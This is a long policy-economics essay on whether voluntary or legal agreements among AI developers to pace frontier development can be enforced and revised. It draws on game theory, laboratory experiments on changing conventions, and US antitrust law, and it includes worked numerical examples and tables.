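The fourth premise matters most, because drift does little harm to parties who can easily amend their rule. But even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because parties who cannot agree on a new rule might abandon the old one and go back to racing.

The condition for a self-enforcing agreement shows when they would. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a developer earned 3 a period by complying, 5 by cheating and 1 in an open race. Suppose the rule becomes less useful, so complying earns less while the other payoffs stay the same.

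| Earnings from complying | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 78% |
| Below 1.4 | impossible |

A purely voluntary rule can therefore last beyond the point where it is most useful, but it will tend to collapse before it becomes worthless. If the inspectors catch 30% of violations, the agreement fails before the value of complying falls to 2, even though 2 is still better than a race. A law removes this limit because developers can't opt out of it.

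### Waiting for someone else to move

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that an industry can get trapped in an inferior technical standard, even when a better one is available, if firms are unsure about each other's preferences. Economists call this *excess inertia*. They found that it cannot happen if all the firms have the same preferences and complete information.

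Suppose two developers get 2 each under an old rule and would get 3 each under a new one. If only one switches, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. If A switches first, B gets 3 by following and 1 by staying with the old rule. A knows this, so it switches and B follows, with no need for a contract.

If A thinks there is only a 60% chance that B likes the new rule enough to follow, moving first is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, which is less than the 2 it gets by staying. If B has the same doubts about A, neither moves, even if each would have followed the other immediately. The chance that B will move first makes waiting more attractive. If A puts that chance at 30%, waiting is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.3, and A has to be about 77% sure that B would follow before it will move first.

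Farrell and Saloner found that talking, the obvious remedy, helps firms that all want the change but can make a change less likely when one firm is reluctant. The others might have moved first and left that firm no choice but to follow, but they are less likely to do so once it announces its reluctance.

Moving first is particularly risky for a developer under a pacing agreement, because it looks like cheating. Suppose a company replaced its 60-day wait with a safety test, and its new model passed on the tenth day. Its rivals would see it using the model 50 days early, and some might start racing in response. If moving alone is worth −3 instead of 0, A has to be more than 83% sure that B will follow, even if it ignores the chance that B will go first.

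The burden of a gradual change also falls unevenly. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that when users switch one by one, the first to switch bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. They also described the opposite failure, *excess momentum*, in which a group switches too readily because those who switch ignore the harm to those left on the old standard. If three large developers adopted a new auditing system, the others might have to follow even if the old one had served the group better.

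### When today's choice becomes tomorrow's default

A party may also refuse a change it would like today because it fears being stuck with it later. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) analysed bargaining in which preferences change over time and each agreement stays in force until the parties agree on another.

Suppose a cautious developer and a bold one have agreed on a 60-day wait that they can change only together. A new monitoring tool makes the wait unnecessary for now, so each would gain 1 this quarter by dropping it. But there is a 50% chance that a more dangerous kind of model appears next quarter. The cautious developer would then lose 4 without a wait, while the bold one would still gain 1 and veto bringing the wait back. The table shows the cautious developer's expected payoff relative to keeping the wait throughout.

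| Choice this quarter | This quarter | Next quarter, no new danger | Next quarter, new danger | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the wait | +1 | +1 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Keep the wait | 0 | +1 (both then drop it) | 0 | +0.5 |

The cautious developer refuses, although both developers would benefit today. It would agree if the wait were automatically restored after one quarter, because its average total would then be 1.5. The same reasoning can block a sensible tightening of the rule. After an accident, the bold developer may refuse a longer wait that it would welcome for a few months, because the cautious developer could then keep the longer wait in place forever.

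Dziuda and Loeper found that parties disagree more often under these conditions than when the default doesn't depend on their last agreement. In some cases they never agree on anything again. This can happen even to parties with almost identical preferences, if they are patient enough. In the example, the cautious developer refuses if it values next quarter more than half as much as this one.

Patient developers are less tempted to cheat on a pacing agreement and also more likely to block changes to it. Developers who expect the race to end soon worry less about which rule will be the default later, but they are more tempted to cheat, so inspectors have to catch more violations.

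A later paper, *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018), connects the third and fourth premises. It found that this strategic disagreement grows when an institution requires broader consensus and when circumstances are more volatile. Rapid technical change would then make AI developers' rule go out of date sooner and make the developers less willing to amend it.

Side payments could sometimes solve the problem. In the example, dropping the wait makes the bold developer 1.5 better off on average and the cautious one 1 worse off, so both would be better off if the bold developer paid the cautious one 1.2. However, rivals would need careful legal advice before one paid the other to accept a looser limit on development.

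### Uncertainty about who will lose

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that a majority can reject a change that would benefit a majority. They wanted to explain why countries put off trade reforms that became popular once governments had introduced them.

Suppose five developers vote on replacing a compute limit with a safety test. Two have models that are easy to monitor and know they will gain 2 points each. Of the other three, one will gain 2 points and two will lose 2 points each, but none of the three knows which it will be. Each expects to lose two-thirds of a point on average, so all three vote no and the proposal fails by three to two. If someone had imposed the test, three developers would have gained from it and voted to keep it.

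If developers adopt a change that looks good and then find that it hurts most of them, the majority can vote to reverse it. But if a good change looks bad in advance, they don't adopt it, and that mistake persists.

Uncertainty can also favour a new rule. If none of the five knew how they would do on the test, each would expect to gain 0.4, and they would adopt it unanimously. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* similarly argues that today's developers may find it easier to agree on ways of preventing conflict between their future AI systems than those systems would, because the developers can't yet tell whom each arrangement favours. Rivals can therefore agree most easily while they are all equally ignorant, but by the time a rule visibly needs changing, some of them probably know how the change would affect them.

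### Vetoes and competing replacements

If every party has to agree, a change can fail even when most of them want it. Suppose each of the six signatories of the White House Accord has an 80% chance of approving an amendment, independently of the others. The chance that all six approve it is only 26%. If four votes were enough, the amendment would have about a 90% chance of passing. Real signatories' views would be correlated, which would make unanimity more likely than 26%. But a party with a veto can withhold consent even to a change it likes, in order to get something in return.

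Developers would have good reason to insist on vetoes. Without them, companies that were behind could vote to lengthen the wait whenever a rival finished a better model, so the leader might refuse to sign.

Parties may also agree that the old rule is bad but disagree about what should replace it. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Here, A prefers a compute limit and B prefers a safety test. They keep the old rule unless both back the same replacement.

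| | B backs the compute limit | B backs the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the compute limit** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A backs the safety test** | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |

Either replacement is better for both than the old rule. But suppose the new rule will last until the end of a 20-quarter period. If A gives in immediately, it earns 3 a quarter, or 60 in total. If it holds out for *n* quarters and B then gives in, A earns 2*n* + 4(20 − *n*), which is more than 60 as long as *n* is below 10. So A is willing to keep the old rule for more than two years if it is confident that B will eventually yield. B can reason the same way. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues more generally that when states expect to live with a treaty for a long time, they have more reason to keep it but also more reason to haggle over its terms.

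People who want to pace AI already disagree about how to do it. The AI Futures Project would start with limits on computing power, and Pachocki suggested a limit on perplexity. Amodei would rather block models that exceed set capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways for firms that need a common technical standard to get out of such a deadlock: independent adoption, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and converters that let different products work together. AI developers could try all four, but following a leader works best when one is clearly ahead, and the frontier developers are close together. The equivalent of a converter would be an agreement that accepts either of two rules as long as an evaluator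 considers them equally strict. Relying on an evaluator's judgment would reintroduce the discretion that developers adopted a fixed rule to avoid.

### Compliance costs, incumbents and legislation

A company that has already built a system to comply with one rule has less reason to switch to another, even if it correctly ignores the money it can't get back. Suppose a company has spent $100 million on a system for the old rule, and the system costs $10 million a year to run. A system for an equally good new rule would cost $60 million to build and $5 million a year to run. A company starting from nothing would choose the new rule, but the company with the old system would be spending $60 million to save $5 million a year, so the switch would take 12 years to pay for itself.

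The Accord's signatories are making such investments before they know exactly what they must comply with, because they have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The American Conservative puts Anthropic's payments to Accenture for its work as an evaluator at $1 billion over five years. Teams and auditors can adapt to new rules more easily than specialised equipment can, so these costs alone probably won't keep the companies on an old rule. But auditors who earn money from a rule have a reason to defend it.

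Some developers may also want to keep a rule because it handicaps their competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, described the combination of regulation and an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. If all the parties gain from a rule at the expense of newcomers and customers, they are a successful cartel. They aren't locked in, because they prefer no alternative, so better procedures for amending the rule won't help. If only one party gains, it may use its veto to lock in the rest.

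Legislation would make the rules harder to abandon and, in many cases, harder to amend. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait at any time, but it could not drop a 60-day wait required by law. Amodei would let an expert agency set the capability thresholds, which should make them easier to amend, but the terms Lifland quoted would allow the agency only to lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants federal law to be a floor, so that states can demand more. If Congress later relaxed a requirement that several states had copied, developers would still have to comply with the state versions.

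### How American antitrust law treats a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. A joint slowdown looks a lot like a restriction of output, because developers would be agreeing to release better products later than they otherwise would.

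Safety may not be much of a defence, even under the rule of reason. Felstead points to *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which an engineering association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court.

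The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact carries the highest risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back the others. The commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Holland & Knight adds that courts would treat companies more favorably if they funded safety research together but set their timetables separately.

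On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in Northern California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the essay on 12 September. They also cite the employees' July statement. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

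The plaintiffs may struggle to show an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has to contain facts that suggest one, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Neither Altman nor Musk committed to a limit on speed in his reply to Amodei. A detailed pacing agreement would give plaintiffs a much stronger case. Subscribers who won could collect three times the losses they proved.

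Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

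The reaction was mostly hostile. Senator Josh Hawley answered "no, no, no" to the companies' proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more accommodating. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he said the department might update its guidance and would meet any laboratory that asked, though none had by mid-September. That guidance, from 2014, lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq notes that it may not settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

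The possible forms of legal protection differ in how much they cover and how easily someone can change them.

| Protection | What it does | How the terms change |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to slow down | Developers obey a law and don't need an agreement | Congress amends the law, or an agency adjusts it if it has the power |
| Statutory exemption | Makes certain agreements lawful | Congress amends the law |
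| Registration of a joint research venture | Guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, for activities the companies have disclosed | The companies file a new notice |
| General guidance | Explains what the agencies intend to prosecute | The agencies revise or withdraw it |
| Business review letter | States whether the Justice Department intends to challenge one particular plan | The companies submit the new plan |

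Guidance and review letters don't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though courts may take them into account. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts asked opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that Congress might codify rules that technology then makes obsolete, whereas agencies can more easily amend or withdraw guidance.

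A clearance for specific terms could discourage revision. Suppose the Justice Department issued a letter approving a 60-day wait, and 18 months later the companies wanted to replace the wait with a test of how well they could monitor a new model. The letter would not cover the test, so the companies would have to apply again. Working out the details would also require them to discuss how fast to develop their products, and those discussions would be unprotected. Their lawyers might well advise them to keep the old rule. This is an inference from how review letters work, and a second letter might prove quick and routine. If the inference is right, general guidance on how rivals may set and revise safety rules would entrench any one rule less than approving a particular number of days would.

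Antitrust law also adds to excess inertia by making rivals nervous about telling each other they want a change. But it makes any agreement without clearance more fragile, since a single lawsuit could end it.

### The keyboard dispute

Some economists doubt that harmful lock-in happens often. The debate has centered on the typewriter keyboard, an example Paul David made famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s, when typewriters jammed easily. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout meant to be faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. But typists kept learning QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices kept buying those machines because typists knew QWERTY.

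Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found that the Navy had compared its groups of typists poorly, and that Dvorak, then serving in the Navy as an expert on such studies, may have been involved. They gave more weight to an experiment that Earle Strong ran for the US government in 1956. Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout, and they needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists, who improved faster. If the Dvorak keyboard was hardly any better, people lost little by staying with QWERTY.

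Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that markets tend to correct serious mistakes. If a new standard is worth far more than the cost of switching, someone can make money by organising the switch. A maker of Dvorak typewriters, for instance, could have offered free training. They concluded that economists had proved very few cases, if any, in which people stayed stuck with a standard that was clearly worth replacing.

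Their challenge partly applies to AI developers. Six companies can negotiate much more easily than millions of typists and their employers, which makes lock-in less likely. But no one owns or can sell a better pacing rule, so no entrepreneur would profit from persuading the companies to adopt it. And while a typist could learn a new keyboard without anyone's permission, a developer that changes a shared rule on its own may start a race.

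By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, someone who thinks AI developers are locked into a rule would have to show that a better one was available at the time, not just that the old rule looks foolish in hindsight. They would also have to show that the better rule was worth the difficulty of switching and that the developers still failed to adopt it.

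## Laboratory tests of whether groups stay stuck with a bad rule

Economists can let a group in a laboratory settle on one convention and then offer it a better one, which allows them to test what they can't test by rerunning the history of the typewriter keyboard. The experimenters know the alternative is better because they set the payoffs. Liebowitz and Margolis found that this had not been established for QWERTY. Some groups in the experiments left the worse convention within a few rounds, while others kept it to the end.

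### Groups limited by their weakest member

In a *weak-link game*, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Security at AI companies may work this way. If a dangerous model could escape from any of six companies, the most careless one largely determines the risk to all of them. A new auditing standard that is useless until every company adopts it has the same structure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each member of a group chooses an effort level from 1 to 7, pays 1 for each level of their own effort, and receives 2 for each level of the lowest effort in the group. Each member ends up with 7 if all choose 7, and with 1 if all choose 1. Both outcomes are stable, but a member who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 loses 5.

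If the others will choose either 1 or 7, choosing 7 earns more on average than choosing 1 only when the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, a member needs to be just over 50% sure that the other will choose 7. In a group of six, a member needs to be 87% sure of each of the other five, and in a group of 16, almost 96% sure of each of the others.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had people play a game of this kind repeatedly without talking. Large groups fell to the lowest effort, the worst of the stable outcomes, while pairs who stayed together mostly reached the highest effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributed this to uncertainty about what the other players would do, which standard theories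 of how players choose between stable outcomes did not capture.

Groups that fail to coordinate can recover. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) first let groups fail to coordinate when the reward for doing so was low, then raised the reward. Coordination improved, and small increases worked as well as large ones. When the reward later fell, the groups that had reached a higher level of effort mostly maintained it.

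The invented numbers illustrate a possible reason. In a group of six, raising the reward from 2 to 3 per level lowers the confidence each member needs in each of the others from 87% to 80%. Raising the reward to 4 lowers the required confidence only a little further, to 76%. Once members have watched each other choose 7 for several rounds, they are confident enough to keep doing so when the reward returns to 2. A temporary incentive could therefore move developers to a better rule permanently, if all of them do better under the new rule once they have switched.

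A group can keep failing without being stuck, though. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli pointed out that very cautious people may choose the bad outcome in every round, whatever happened before. But caution alone would not easily explain why Brandts and Cooper's groups kept their higher effort after the rewards fell, so a group's history probably matters too.

In a companion study, *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), the same two economists gave each group a manager who could raise pay or send messages. Messages worked better than higher pay, especially when they asked for a specific, high level of effort and explained that everyone would benefit from it.

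### Leaving an inferior platform

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tried to create lock-in and failed. Their 80 participants played in groups of four, according to a summary by HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked. Each group chose between two trading platforms over 15 rounds, but only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five.

Each group had four traders, two of each type, like buyers and sellers, and each type wanted to be on the same platform as the other. After the access fee, each trader earned 9 a round if all four were on the better platform, and 7 or 8, depending on the version of the experiment, if all four were on the worse one. A trader who moved alone earned 1.

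Every group ended up on the better platform. That platform gained users more slowly when it had the higher fee, but it still had 90% of them after four rounds. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in exists mainly "in the minds of theorists".

In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with Norwegian students and got almost the same result. They then raised one payoff, so that a seller left alone on the worse platform with both buyers earned 19 instead of 8. After that change, players chose the better platform less than 30% of the time in the last ten rounds. The higher payoff shouldn't have mattered, because either buyer would do better by leaving than by competing for the one seller, so the situation can't last.

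The groups did not settle on the worse platform either. Participants changed platforms in 27% of rounds, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland found that people tended to repeat choices that had recently paid them well, so an occasional high payoff kept bringing them back to the platform that had produced it. Giving the worse platform a head start made participants about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better one, though this effect was less certain under the original payoffs.

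When AI developers replace one rule with another, a company could gain a similar windfall by moving late. If it kept to a looser old rule for a few months after its rivals had moved, it might gain a large lead, even if it intended to follow them eventually. If the experiment is any guide, the developers would probably end up in disorder, with no rule in force, rather than with a stable bad rule.

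### Norms that outlast people's preferences

A rule that starts out good and later becomes bad is closer to what people fear for AI. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, created such rules in experiments with 1,020 students in 54 "societies", most of them with 20 members.

In each round, the computer paired members at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm in every society. Then members' payoffs switched to favour green, one member at a time in random order, until everyone would have been better off if the whole society switched to green. Everyone knew this was happening and how fast. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first to switch paid the most.

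Let *b* be the extra amount a member earns from the preferred colour and *p* the maximum penalty. Suppose a share *q* of the society already chooses green, and treat the penalty as fixed to keep the sum simple. Someone who chooses blue meets a green partner with probability *q*, and someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q*. Green is then the better choice when

*b* > *p*(1 − *q*) − *pq*, or ***q* > ½ − *b*/(2*p*)**

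The rising penalty in the experiment gives the same threshold. If *b* is 14% of *p*, 43% of the society has to move before the rest gain by following, compared with 30% if *b* is 40% of *p*.

Some people will move earlier because they expect to set an example. In Andreoni and colleagues' model, a person will go first at the 43% threshold only if they believe it will bring the change forward by about six rounds. At the 30% threshold, one and a half rounds is enough. The model implied that societies would change when the threshold was below about 35% and would not change when it was higher. This was correct for 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions below.

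| Condition | Threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Members learn of others' choices faster | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for the earliest movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other societies | 43% | 4 of 6 |
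| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

With six societies in each condition, the difference between three and four means little. But the poll's effect is large for something that changed no one's payoffs. Faster information about others' choices hardly helped, and it discouraged some people who might have switched first by showing them that nearly everyone was still choosing blue.

Members who could set the penalty made it too high and raised it over time, especially after they had lost money to a mismatch. If a rival's early move to a new rule surprised developers, they might also make the penalties for departing from the old one harsher, which would discourage improvements along with cheating.

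David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy emphasize ignorance more in *'Everybody's doing it'* (2020). In their experiment, bad norms persisted mainly when people were unsure what others preferred, and when the pressure to conform was strong. But Andreoni and colleagues' baseline societies kept a bad norm although everyone knew how preferences were changing, so knowing what others prefer isn't always enough to end one. A poll tells each member what the others want, and each member also knows that the others have seen the result.

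### How few people can overturn a convention

Most members of these societies waited for someone else to act first. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment that included people who would not wait. They recruited 194 participants into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They gained 10 cents each if the names matched and lost 10 cents each if they didn't.

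Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters began to insist on another. In five groups, confederates made up 21% or less of the members, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other members switched. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

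A minority of 25% can change the majority's choice because members see only what their own partners choose, and a few members will by chance meet mostly confederates. Centola and colleagues could predict about 80% of choices by assuming that people used whichever name had been most common among their last 12 or so partners. If confederates make up 25% of a group, a member has about a 1.4% chance that at least seven of their last 12 partners were confederates. If confederates make up 15%, the chance is about 0.07%. Each person who switches then makes the new name more common among the partners that others meet.

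Centola and colleagues warned that the 25% figure is not universal. In their simulations, a minority of less than 10% was enough when people liked the new convention twice as much as the old one, while longer memories raised the required share to 40%.

### Why some groups moved and others did not

The loss from moving first explains part of the difference. In the two versions of Hossain and Morgan's experiment, someone who moved alone gave up 3 or 7 points in that round for every point they would gain per round once everyone had moved. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, this ratio was about 6 in the baseline, 1.5 with the larger benefit and 0.9 with the smaller penalty. Lower ratios clearly helped their societies of 20 to move. But Hossain and Morgan's groups of four moved even at a ratio of 7, so the loss can't be the whole explanation.

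Group size probably matters as well. In a group of four, the first person to change is already a quarter of the group and needs only three others to follow. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, half of the smaller societies changed at a threshold where none of the six full-sized ones did, but the smaller societies' transitions were slow and their members earned less than those in any other condition.

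Timing may matter just as much. In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, the better platform opened to all four participants in the same round, which gave them an obvious moment to move. In the Norwegian replication, more than 60% of participants chose it straight away. In the colour experiment, preferences changed one person at a time, and participants had no obvious moment to switch unless the poll gave them one.

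These experiments also differ in whether the new convention was better than the old one. The new platforms were better, and the new colours eventually were too, but the new name in Centola and colleagues' experiment was no better than the old. Their result shows that a stubborn minority can change a convention, but it doesn't show that groups will adopt better ones.

### What carries over to AI developers

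Six companies are closer in number to Hossain and Morgan's groups than to a society of 20, and their chief executives can talk to each other, which most of these participants could not do. Both facts make developers less likely to keep a rule they all want to change. They could also easily copy the poll by having an evaluator they all trust ask each company in confidence whether it would accept a particular replacement if the others did, and publish only the total. The poll would help less if the companies wanted different rules, because everyone in Andreoni and colleagues' societies came to want the same colour.

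The 25% figure does not apply to AI developers, even though two of six companies would exceed it, because developers don't meet anonymous partners at random. Each knows exactly which rivals have switched and can wait to see what happens to them. Centola and colleagues' confederates also lost nothing by persisting, whereas Andreoni and colleagues found that most people who started a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

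A participant who switched too early lost a few cents or points and started the next round on equal terms with everyone else. A developer that follows a new rule while its rivals do not may fall permanently behind, so it needs to be much more confident than a participant did that the others will switch too. Hossain and Morgan's result is therefore weaker evidence about AI developers than about most markets.

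That confidence is harder to get when people can hide what they do. In all these games, the computer recorded and counted each person's choice, so nobody could pretend to have changed platforms. But a developer could announce that it had replaced its waiting period with a safety test, then use a new model early and run the test badly, and its rivals might not find out for months.

The participants also had to choose one convention or another, whereas developers could abandon conventions altogether and go back to racing. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether a group will replace a bad rule, but much less about whether an agreement would survive the attempt.

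## How agreements can be designed for revision

Participants in the laboratory experiments could switch conventions whenever they liked, but AI developers would need a procedure for changing their rule, and that procedure affects whether they follow the rule in the meantime. If any company can reopen negotiations over a 60-day wait, each will try to do so just after it finishes a strong model, when the wait hurts it most. But a wait that nobody can renegotiate will eventually apply to models for which it makes no sense.

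Several kinds of terms allow an agreement to change without encouraging the parties to constantly try to escape it. Each depends on the parties being able to observe something, and rival AI developers often can't observe the event that would justify a change.

### Why the power to forgive can weaken a rule

A penalty deters cheating only if the cheater expects the others to impose it. Under the grim trigger, a single violation ends cooperation permanently, which hurts the innocent party as much as the cheater. Once the violation has happened, both would be better off forgiving it and starting again, so a developer that foresees this has little reason to fear the penalty.

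Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, illustrates the problem with a small game. With his payoffs, and two AI developers as the players, it has three stages:

1. **First quarter.** If both developers keep to a strict limit, each earns 4. If one switches to a loose limit while the other stays strict, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.
2. **Talks.** Both developers see what happened and can discuss what to do next.
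3. **Last quarter.** Two outcomes are stable. Both can keep to the loose limit and earn 3 each, or both can race and earn 1 each. The strict limit isn't stable any more, because no later quarter remains in which to punish a cheat.

Suppose first that the talks never take place. The developers plan to keep to the loose limit in the last quarter if both complied in the first, and to race if either cheated. A developer that complies in the first quarter earns 4 + 3 = 7, and one that cheats earns 5 + 1 = 6, so both comply.

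If the two developers can talk after one has cheated, they will forgive the cheating, because both then earn 3 instead of 1. Cheating therefore earns 5 + 3 = 8, and the strict limit fails in the first quarter. The most each can now earn is 3 per quarter, or 6 in total, which is one point less than if they could not forgive cheating.

The strict limit can survive even if the developers sometimes forgive violations. If they forgive a violation with probability *r*, a cheater expects a payoff of 6 + 2*r*, which is less than the 7 it would get by complying as long as *r* is below one half. A procedure that makes forgiveness moderately difficult can therefore be enough to sustain the limit.

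Developers could also make it harder to cancel a penalty than to amend the rule for the future. An outsider would have to control the penalty, because companies that can agree to amend a rule can also agree to cancel a penalty. For example, each company could leave a deposit with a trustee who must pay it out after a proven violation.

### Penalties that the innocent party wants to impose

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin looked for agreements that could survive even if the parties were always free to renegotiate. An agreement contains a plan for what the parties will do in each situation, including after someone has cheated. If both parties would be better off under one of these plans than under another, they will abandon the worse plan when they reach it. A self-enforcing agreement is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it contains no such pair of plans.

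The grim trigger fails this test, but a penalty that benefits the innocent party can pass it. In Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 3 and the other loses 1. The following penalty works for patient players:

1. After a violation, the cheater cooperates for one period while the other player does not. The cheater loses 1 and the other player earns 3.
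2. If the cheater goes through with this, both cooperate again from the next period.
3. If the cheater refuses, its penance starts again.

The innocent player doesn't want to forgive the cheater, because it earns 3 from the penance instead of 2. The cheater accepts the penance because refusing would raise its payoff by 1 now and lower it by 3 in the next period. The original violation has the same effect on the cheater's payoff, so neither is worthwhile if the discount factor is above one third.

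This assumes that the other player always discovers the violation. If inspectors discover only 10% of violations and the discount factor is 0.9, the penance has to last five periods. The other player must also be able to see whether the cheater is performing the penance.

Under a pacing agreement, a developer caught using a model early could have to wait an extra period while its rivals continued their research. The rivals would gain from enforcing this penalty, whereas a return to open racing would hurt them too. However, they might prefer to waive the penalty if their faster research would put everyone at risk.

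Renegotiation also limits how unequal an agreement can be. Two sufficiently patient firms that can't renegotiate can sustain any division of a monopoly's profits that gives something to each. Farrell and Maskin found that if the firms can renegotiate, each must get at least about a ninth of the profits when they compete by choosing how much to produce, and almost a third when they compete on price. A pacing agreement that left one AI developer with very little might fail for the same reason.

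Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. The basic result has held up well. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that almost every game between two sufficiently patient players has an efficient agreement that passes the weak test. With six developers, a group may also deviate together, a complication that Ray mentions.

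The weak test can also pass an agreement when both parties would prefer an entirely different one. Farrell and Maskin's stronger test rejects such agreements, but in some games no agreement passes it. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* instead models how players make and answer proposals. In that model, renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist, which suggests that the rules for proposing a change can matter as much as the penalties.

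### Escape clauses with a price

An escape clause lets a party suspend its obligation in stated conditions, usually with a penalty. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) asked why most trade agreements have one. In their model, two governments repeatedly choose their trade barriers while domestic firms press them for protection, and this pressure varies unpredictably. Each government knows how much pressure it is under but not how much the other faces. A government can comply, accept a penalty to suspend its obligations for one period, or break the agreement and end cooperation.

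The size of the penalty determines which it does. Suppose that the future of a pacing agreement is worth 18 more to a developer than an open race, and that the others always discover a violation. The gain from suspending the rule for a quarter is usually 2, sometimes 10 and occasionally 30. Treating the value of 18 as fixed gives these results:

| Price of suspension | Gain of 2 | Gain of 10 | Gain of 30 |
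|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends |
| 5 | Complies | Suspends | Suspends |
| 15 | Complies | Complies | Suspends |
| 25 | Complies | Complies | Leaves for good |

If the penalty for suspending the rule is 1, the developer suspends it every quarter, so the rule does not restrain anyone. If the penalty is 25, the developer would rather leave the agreement than accept it, so the clause allowing suspension is useless. Penalties between these two values allow the agreement to survive an emergency.

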